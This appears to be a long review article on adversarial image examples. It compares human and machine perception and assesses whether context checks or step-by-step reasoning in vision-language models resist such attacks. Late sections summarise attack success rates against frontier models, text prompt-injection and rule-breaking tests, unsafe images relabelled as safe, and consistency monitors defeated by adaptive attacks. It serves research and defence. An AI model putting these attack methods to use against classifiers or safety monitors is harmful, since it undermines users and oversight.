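A person who looks at the altered panda picture says "panda". They might perceive some evidence for "gibbon" and reject it as absurd, as the context explanation suggests, or the picture might never look like a gibbon to them at all. Experimenters can partly separate these possibilities by limiting how long people see a picture, or by giving them only wrong answers to choose from.

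### The crocodile conjecture

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) made the clearest claim that people are immune to such small changes. They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the change, the network labelled the bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile". Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within this limit would make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile.

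They accept that, strictly speaking, nobody knows, because nobody can run the usual attacks on a brain. But they say they would be proved wrong if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" after seeing the altered picture in the centre of their view for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They doubt this will happen, because people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to each pixel cannot move an object's outline much.

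The conjecture uses the strict definition of an attack that researchers apply to networks. An attack has to work on any picture, and a targeted attack has to produce any chosen label. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore exclude pictures that are simply hard to recognise, ambiguous pictures such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and visual illusions, which depend on particular arrangements of shapes. They also consider *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the name of a popular set of difficult but unaltered photographs, a misnomer.

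*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies how people respond to ambiguous pictures. The study collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about generated digit-like pictures that networks were uncertain or disagreed about. People also read many of these pictures in different ways, which makes the pictures useful for studying perception, but they provide little evidence about small changes to clear pictures.

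An adversarial change can be visible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that if such changes had to be invisible, people could not have adversarial examples by definition, because a change that alters what someone sees is visible. Still, people often miss changes well above the conjecture's limit. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which people looked for altered pictures in a set of 50, half of them clean. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when the budget was 16 steps in 255, and 27.4% when it was 8. Visibility also depends on the attack. In another test, ten people saw 40 attacked pictures and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of those made by one method and about 30% of those made by two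 others.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

The human visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, while the networks in most of these experiments pass information only forwards. Elsayed and colleagues wanted to limit the time available for feedback, so they showed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and followed it with a burst of high-contrast random patterns. The 38 participants had to choose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

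The researchers made the changes by attacking ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The attacks changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but too small to mislead most people who have time to look. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks not used to make the attacks, the upside-down patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

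Elsayed and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with the attacks than with the upside-down patterns. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the increase was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether an attack causes mistakes just by hiding an important part of the animal. They included pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the options were "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the attacker's label more than half the time. Hiding part of an aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat", so the changes must have carried some information that people could use.

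Elsayed and colleagues considered that slower feedback might normally protect people. They also suggested that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to some other set of changes, which an attack on feedforward networks would not find.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment tested people at the edge of their ability. Participants got only about 75% of clean pictures right, when guessing would give 50%, and the two labels in each pair were similar. The pictures also extended well into peripheral vision. They add that feedback cannot be essential in principle, because any network with feedback that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a longer feedforward network that computes the same thing.

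Later experiments suggest a smaller role for feedback than the first one did. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people take as long as they liked over the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was still 13.5% with the attacks, compared with 8.9% with the control patterns. They suspect that the changes hid useful parts of some pictures, in which case extra time would not have helped much.

### Small biases with unlimited time

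Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps out of 255, with no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a member of some class. In the most informative version of the experiment, with 389 participants, neither picture showed that class. For example, people saw two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different label, and had to say which was more cat-like.

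People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture that the networks would choose. The bias in this version averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across all sizes of change, and it was greater for larger changes. People's answers for the same pair of pictures depended on which class the researchers asked about, so they were not simply choosing the clearer or less distorted picture. Two other versions, with 389 and 396 participants, also found a bias and ruled out further explanations.

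With changes of 2 steps in 255, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the changes agreed on 85.3%. If people followed the change on some trials and guessed on the rest, the change decided about 4% of their answers. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

Of the results here, only these come from changes within the crocodile conjecture's limit, and they do not refute it. A slight preference between two omelette pictures is a much weaker effect than calling an omelette a cat. When people had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. But the results count against the stronger belief that people are completely insensitive to such changes.

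In a further experiment with 396 people, participants preferred changes made with self-attention networks, which combine information from across the whole picture, to changes made with convolutional networks. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape, and their changes followed the edges in the picture more closely. People's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of these edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. This fits the idea that some adversarial changes contain real evidence for the wrong label, although people give that evidence very little weight.

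The researchers suggest four reasons for the difference in weight. People learn from richer experience than a set of still photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming things, represent objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections. Some of these could count as context in a broad sense, but none is a final check that rejects absurd labels.

### Changes that alter what people see

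Ordinary networks may be poor tools for finding image changes that affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared changes made with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with adversarially trained versions of it. They showed 119 people the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them which of nine kinds of animal they saw.

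Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at an L2 length of 30. At the same length, changes made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on length, had no such effect. The changes made with the adversarially trained network were therefore unusually efficient at altering what people saw.

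The results did not depend much on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, or on the starting picture. The success rate was 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for random noise. This meets the part of Wichmann and Geirhos's definition that requires an attack to work on any picture.

The changes were too large to meet the other part of the crocodile conjecture. They had an L2 length of 30, which is about 20 steps in 255 for every value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture. The conjecture allows at most 2.55 steps, or an L2 length of about 3.9. Still, 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of length 30 does not stop people recognising objects. So people, like networks, are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. The same disruption took about twice as large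 a change for people as for an adversarially trained network.

These people may not have been fooled. If a change turns a dog into something that looks like a bird, "bird" may be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their pictures kept their original class because people with enough time still recognised it. That argument does not work when people keep giving the new label however long they look.

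### How much of the robustness gap is real

The same difficulty affects the standard tests of robust networks, which assume that a change within the budget never alters the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined this assumption for CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 steps in 255. The best networks label nearly 100% of clean pictures correctly. Under attack, the paper's best network reached 73.71%, about 3 points above the previous record.

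To find out whether more computation would close this gap, they adversarially trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted formulas to the results. For generated pictures as good as real ones, the loss in their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. The researchers converted the predicted loss into accuracy and found that it would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

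Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the best network, and on average they were right about 64% of the time. If we assume that they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

The researchers found that 727 of the altered pictures no longer fitted their labels. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed something else. The others were too ambiguous to label.

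Removing the invalid pictures raised people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%, but the network's accuracy rose only to 79.49%. People could still recognise a little over 70% of the pictures that fooled the network, so most of its failures were also failures by human standards.

The 90% figure for people is a rough estimate. The three judges belonged to the research team. Nobody had designed the changes to fool them, so a direct attack on human vision might lower their accuracy further. But some of their errors may have had other causes, since CIFAR-10 pictures are very small and the judges also mislabelled some of the clean versions. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

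*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar observation about CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. When attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 fooled a network that combines several resolutions, they quite often changed what people saw too. This preliminary observation supports the view that the usual limit on changes to small pictures is too high.

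### Where robust networks and people still differ

Adversarial training makes a network's weak points more like people's, but Reznik and colleagues found that the network still classifies pictures differently than people do. They used 1,008 pictures from an image generator, each made so that two of their four robust classifiers confidently disagreed about it. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

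The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers being compared always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice and their average had to be 50%. The classifiers' scores therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

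A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a smaller gap than in the headline figures.

Brain scans also point to a partial match between people and robust networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares models of the brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that small targeted changes revealed brain-like directions in models built on robust networks, but not in those built on standard ones. Most of the changes were too small for people to see, and according to the paper, their effect on the brain itself is unknown.

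People can also fail where a network succeeds. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes that left pictures unrecognisable to people but preserved a network's correct label. On CIFAR-10, the network classified every picture correctly with almost complete confidence, even when the objects had become coloured noise. A second network, used as a stand-in for people, recognised only 48.5% of the most altered pictures. A pilot with five people also found a gap, but five is too few to measure it well. Adversarial training did not prevent the effect. People's ability to reject absurd labels cannot explain it, because the network's label is correct here and people cannot see why.

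### Guessing the machine's label

People can sometimes guess how a network labelled a strange picture. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most, they told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were the meaningless patterns made by Nguyen and colleagues, such as the "baseball" with red stitching.

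Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed on average. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
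| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: match one of 8 pictures to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose from 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
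| Altered 3D objects: 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a person who matched the network on only two of 48 pictures counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the network by this method. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

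Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the three labels other than the network's were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When all four labels shared some obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a pattern with a bright orange curve could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network had labelled the same patterns with over 99% confidence when choosing from 1,000 labels.

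Agreement also depended on the choice of pictures. For each of ten categories, the researchers compared two patterns that the network labelled confidently. People agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like the label, and below chance on those that looked least like it. For new static-like pictures made to fool AlexNet or ResNet-18, agreement was at chance. When the other labels were plausible, agreement was no higher than chance even for patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks.

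The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Zhou and Firestone showed that people can detect some of the features that networks use. The reanalysis doesn't overturn that result, but it counters the stronger impression that people generally classify the images as the network does.

### Rejecting a label or never seeing it

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A classifier's forced choice of label doesn't record this difference. People choosing from the same list can pick "baseball" for a pattern of red stitching without believing they are looking at a baseball.

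In this case, people do seem to reject the label. They see the stitching, understand why it suggests a baseball, and know that the picture doesn't show one. A plausibility check might help a network with pictures like this.

Zhou and Firestone doubt, however, that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options. The omelette experiment gives this doubt some support. If people normally perceived strong evidence for "cat" and then rejected it, they should have answered much as a network does when no answer was sensible. Instead they agreed with the attack only 52% of the time when the alterations were smallest. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, so they were not aware of rejecting evidence for "cat".

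Once a change was strong enough to see, people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment also reported the new animal more often than not, and there was no sign that knowing the original protected them. This is only weak evidence that people don't check for plausibility, because every option was an animal and none was absurd. A better test would use a change that makes an object look out of place in its scene, and let people answer that something is wrong with the picture. Borji's task included a "cannot tell" option but had only five participants.

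These experiments do not rule out a role for context in perception. The brain may use expectations to suppress weak evidence before a person becomes aware of it, in which case rejecting a label and never noticing the evidence for it would be partly the same process. Expectations clearly affect how people see incongruous objects at a glance, but nobody has shown that they cause people to ignore adversarial changes.

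Zhou and Firestone favour the simpler explanation that human vision is not sharp enough to pick up changes like those made to the panda image, and add that a monitor may not display them. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this limit on human vision cannot be the main difference between people and networks, since networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle. People see those changes easily and still name the object correctly.

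## What happens when context checks or reasoning are added

If classifiers make absurd mistakes because they lack context, supplying it should prevent many of those mistakes. Researchers have tried this in two main ways. Some have added a check that compares each label with the rest of the picture, which catches many false labels, especially those that clash with the scene. Others have tested vision-language models that reason in words before answering, which could let them reject a label that makes no sense. This reasoning has usually recovered only a small part of the accuracy that an attack removes.

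### Checking a label against its surroundings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check called SCEME for a two-stage object detector, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each one. In their main example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector labels it a speed limit sign. Stop signs usually stand at junctions, near zebra crossings and street names, where a speed limit sign would be out of place.

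SCEME links every proposed region to every other region, and to an extra node that represents the whole scene. Each region starts with the list of numbers that the detector uses to label it, and SCEME adjusts this list using information from the linked regions. The links can capture four kinds of relation:

- Regions that cover the same object should get the same label.
- Some objects tend to appear together, in typical positions and relative sizes.
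- Objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds.
- Objects tend to suit the scene as a whole.

SCEME then combines the region's original numbers and the changes its surroundings made to them into one record. For each label, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder, using only clean pictures, to compress and rebuild these records. When the detector labels a new region, SCEME passes the region's record to the autoencoder for that label. If the detector labels a stop sign "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder rebuilds the record badly because it learned only from records of speed-limit signs. SCEME raises an alarm if the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

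Li and colleagues tested attacks that gave an object the wrong label, hid it, or made the detector report an object that was not there. They scored SCEME by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Across twelve tests on two collections of photographs, SCEME averaged 0.96 and scored above 0.95 in nine. The average was 0.66 for a method that ignores context and looks for changes in the detector's answers when the picture is smoothed and its colours simplified.

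However, a version of SCEME that used only each region's original numbers averaged 0.92, so most of its success did not depend on the explicit links between regions. Those numbers carry some information about the surroundings, because the detector's deeper layers use a wide area of the picture. But the autoencoders may also work largely by detecting when a region does not look like other things with its label. That would be a plausibility check based on knowledge of the object, which could work without a scene.

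The links helped most when false alarms had to be rare. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered stop signs that each method caught.

| Clean regions wrongly flagged | Method without context | SCEME, original numbers only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

The false-alarm rates are per region, so a picture with 300 clean regions would produce 0.3 false alarms on average even at the strictest setting. A false label can also make nearby objects look suspicious. In one picture, the detector mislabelled a horse and SCEME flagged the person beside it as well, though Li and colleagues rarely saw this happen. They designed the alterations to fool only the detector, so the scores do not measure how well SCEME would do against an attacker who takes the check into account.

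### A check that uses only the labels

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) separated the scene from the object's appearance more cleanly. Its system, SCENE-BERT, receives only the detector's labels and each object's rough position on a 3 × 3 grid. It treats each object as a word, such as "bus, top left", and the whole picture as a sentence.

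SCENE-BERT uses a language model trained to predict hidden words in sentences made from the true labels of photographs. To check a new picture, it hides each object in turn and records the probability that the language model gives to the detector's label. The lowest probability is the picture's score, and SCENE-BERT flags the picture if that score is low.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for whole pictures, using the same kind of detector as SCEME. PASCAL VOC and MS COCO are the two collections of photographs.

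| Photographs and check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC, SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| MS COCO, SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

SCENE-BERT has no access to the pixels, so its scores for wrong and invented labels are good evidence that the other objects in a picture can expose a false label. These scores apply only to pictures with more than one object, because the researchers left out the rest. The check did little better than guessing when an attack hid an object in MS COCO, where pictures contain 7.7 objects on average. Removing one object usually leaves a scene that still makes sense.

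SCENE-BERT also caught some errors that SCEME missed, including a bird labelled as a boat and a horse labelled as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders sometimes give more weight to an object's appearance than to its context. This explanation fits the high scores of the version without explicit links.

The researchers found that SCENE-BERT could not detect a false label that suited the scene, such as "car" for a bus. Any check of this kind can expose a false label only if the label is unlikely in that scene. Errors that suit the scene may be common, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that altered pictures often get a label from the same broad group as the right one. Yin and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm, because a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still try to avoid it. That seems right for driving, but in a task such as identifying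 species, nearly every possible error suits the scene.

The check can also wrongly flag real objects that are out of place. SCENE-BERT would be as likely to flag a real train in an office as a false one, the same problem that arose in the earlier calculation with priors. Both teams measured false alarms on ordinary photographs, which contain few out-of-place objects, so we can infer little from their scores about how often the checks wrongly flag such objects.

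### More reasoning helps with text

A model that reasons in words could in principle use all three kinds of context: the scene, knowledge of the object, and the suspicion that someone has tampered with the picture. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving OpenAI's o1 models more computation for reasoning makes them harder to fool. They did not train the models against the attacks.

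More reasoning worked well against many text attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker had placed misleading text. The attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning grew. The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules, which took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. Reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules.

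For pictures, Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs whose pixel values had been changed by up to 16 on a 255-point scale to fool Google's Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, give the attack's success rate on o1-v as 46%, falling only to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Some of this improvement may not reflect resistance to the attack, because Zaremba and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, and more reasoning also made o1-v more accurate on the unaltered photographs. The test was also fairly mild, since the changes weren't designed to fool o1-v.

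A likely reason for the difference is that a model can read misleading text and compare it with the instruction to ignore such text. An altered picture contains no separate passage for the model to identify and ignore.

### What the image encoder passes on

In most vision-language models, an image encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model then receives these numbers along with the question. We can write the model's answer as

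g(E(x), q),

where x is the picture, E is the encoder, q is the question and g is everything that happens afterwards, including the reasoning. Suppose an attack changes the picture so that E(x + δ) equals E(x′), where x′ is a photograph of something else. The language model then receives exactly the same input in both cases, and no amount of reasoning can tell the two pictures apart. Real attacks rarely go this far, so some correct information usually survives for the reasoning to use.

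*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports measurements of how much an attack changes the numbers the language model receives for a picture. With a standard encoder, the numbers for the clean and altered versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, out of a possible 1. With an adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95.

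McDonald and colleagues separated the encoder from the reasoning more completely. Three vision-language models described altered photographs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received only the descriptions, chose the labels. One photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. The model without adversarial training described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, swimming. Claude then chose "redshank", another bird, with a little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

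Across the whole set, extra reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy when the descriptions came from the non-robust model. Given descriptions from a robust model, Claude did better with little reasoning than o1-v did with the most.

### Reasoning with a more robust encoder

McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning adds more robustness when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of picture the attack produces. To test this, they compared three related models on Attack-Bard. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA used an encoder that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned with a small budget. Delta2-LLaVA had much more extensive adversarial training, which covered both its encoder and its responses to instructions. They also tested two much larger models that had not been made robust in this way.

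Each model labelled the pictures both directly and after writing out a description. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the larger models from 1,000. Each table cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Clean pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
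| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Reasoning helped these models classify the clean pictures, which serve as a control. On altered pictures, only the two adversarially trained models had gains that were statistically significant by the researchers' test. This is fairly weak evidence that robustness increases the benefit of reasoning. The difference between a gain of 6.5 points for LLaVA-v1.5 and 9.5 for FARE-LLaVA is six pictures out of 200. Relative to their starting accuracy, all three LLaVA models gained 17% or 18%.

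The table gives much stronger evidence that the encoder matters more than the reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA without reasoning labelled 62.0% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5 with reasoning. Being larger did not protect models against the altered pictures either.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model already trained to reason at length. They adversarially fine-tuned only its image encoder, so the language model doing the reasoning stayed the same. They fixed the length of the reasoning and averaged 30 runs at each setting. Reasoning for thousands of tokens, or pieces of words, significantly improved accuracy on altered pictures only when the encoder had been fine-tuned. The size of the gain depended on the fine-tuning. Some versions started with higher accuracy on these pictures and improved less.

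One of the pictures showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the fine-tuned encoder, the snout was mentioned 28 times in the model's reasoning. With the original encoder, a snout was mentioned four times, but the reasoning included the claim that the insect did not have one and ended in the wrong label. The model with the original encoder therefore had the relevant information about weevils and compared the picture with it, but this check rejected the right label because the model had wrong information about the picture's contents.

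### Putting the context into words

McDonald and colleagues came closest to testing missing context directly by telling models the right answer. In one example, an attacker with full access to the model altered a picture of a round football on grass to get the answer "cube". The researchers added a sentence stating that the ball was round and told the model to trust the text over the picture if the two conflicted. They repeated the sentence up to five times, and ran similar tests on the colour, shape and texture of objects in four pictures.

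Resistance here means the number of steps the attacker's search needed. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, a very large budget, the added text raised the average for LLaVA-v1.5 only from 6.2 to 7.4 steps, but raised it for Delta2-LLaVA from 25.4 to 63.2. FARE-LLaVA gained little at this budget, but at 16/255 its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2.

LLaVA-v1.5 had the correct answer in its prompt, along with an instruction to prefer it, and the attack still succeeded almost as quickly, so lack of context cannot explain that failure. The test was demanding, though, because the attacker's search took the added text into account. When attacks on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded in the football example, they gave the ball a visibly cubic shape, so the answer "cube" had some basis in the altered picture.

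Malik and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that someone might have altered the picture, or that someone certainly had. Under a strong attack, the warnings helped models with a standard encoder only marginally, but helped those with robust encoders more. A general warning does not identify which parts of the model's information are wrong, so a model with a badly corrupted input still has little reliable information to use.

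They also tried to train the later parts of a model to cope with a fragile encoder. A LLaVA model with a standard encoder answered 54.5% of questions about clean pictures correctly and none under their strongest attack, which made changes of up to 8 steps in 255. By default, their adversarial training adjusted the language model and its connection to the encoder, but not the encoder. It lowered the clean score to 36.5% and left the score under attack at zero. With an encoder trained at large scale on altered pictures and their captions, the model scored 51.9% on clean pictures and 25.9% under attack. The same adversarial training then raised the score under attack to 30.2%.

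Adding random noise to the picture before it reached the standard encoder helped much more than the verbal warnings. It raised the similarity between clean and altered pictures from 0.53 to 0.71 and brought accuracy under attack close to that of models with robust encoders. The noise contains no information about the scene or the object, so it must work by disrupting the attack. Malik and colleagues caution that it does not help against attackers who have full knowledge of the defence.

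### Looking at the picture again

Some vision-language models can use visual chain-of-thought, in which the model crops the part of a picture most relevant to the question and uses the crop together with the whole picture to answer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested two models with and without this step. They used four sets of questions and altered the pictures with eight kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, and four adversarial attacks.

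The second look improved accuracy on damaged pictures in 79 of 96 comparisons. But in 70 of the 96, the models lost a larger share of their clean-picture accuracy with the second look than without it. The average loss was 26.3% with the second look and 18.6% without it. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when damage made the model choose the wrong part of the picture, because that error carried over into the answer. Adding crops chosen by a separate object detector raised accuracy by about 6% on average.

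The figures for fragility are rather noisy. On questions about birds, for example, one model without the second look scored 58% on clean pictures and 66% on pictures with zoom blur. The higher accuracy with the second look is probably the more reliable result. A second look has an obvious weakness against adversarial changes, because the crop comes from the same altered picture and passes through the same encoder.

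### Results from newer models

Models from 2026 remain vulnerable even when they reason. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper's explanation is that the attack corrupts the visual evidence before reasoning begins.

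*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares five levels of reasoning in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not consistently lower the attack's success rate. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% at a high reasoning level. One altered picture fooled GPT-5.5 only when it used reasoning. When altered pictures contained unsafe material, the models often labelled them safe and described harmless scenes to justify the label. Because these explanations matched the false labels, checking one against the other would not have revealed the error.

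In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average success rate of 66.7% against three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attacks aimed to make a model's answer match a different, chosen picture, which is harder than causing just any mistake. The attackers also had no access to the models' inner workings. All three papers develop attacks, and each rate comes from an attack that did well in its paper's own tests, so the rates do not measure how often such models fail in ordinary use.

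Reasoning does not seem to make models more robust to ordinary image corruption either. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models trained to reason with the models they were built from. The training often changed accuracy on clean pictures, but both kinds of model kept a similar share of their accuracy when the pictures were corrupted.

### Whether written reasoning works as a check

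A model can write out its reasoning without basing its answer on it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models that other researchers had trained to reason about pictures. On questions mostly about positions and counting, suppressing the written reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised it by more than 5 points in the other two.

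The researchers then left the pictures unaltered but added a misleading caption or began the model's reasoning with a false statement. Accuracy fell substantially, and many of the remaining correct answers contradicted the reasoning the models had just written. Letting the models answer "I'm not sure" did not stop the text from misleading them, and it tended to lower accuracy further. Adding context in words can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

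Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more robust, and their answers more often agreed with their reasoning. Their responses often mentioned the mismatch between caption and picture but did not always resolve it sensibly. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the picture fit a false caption. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent pattern in when the Gemini models followed the picture and when they followed the text.

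Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared three models that control robots from camera images. One did not reason, one reasoned in words, and one repeated an internal calculation without producing words. The third was by far the easiest to disrupt, and changing the number of repetitions made almost no difference. The study tested only one model of each type, so other design differences could explain the result.

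The researchers also tested whether a mismatch between a robot's stated plan and its actions could reveal an attack. Like SCEME and SCENE-BERT, this check is based on finding inconsistencies. It seemed almost perfect at first, but it did no better than chance against attacks designed to account for it.
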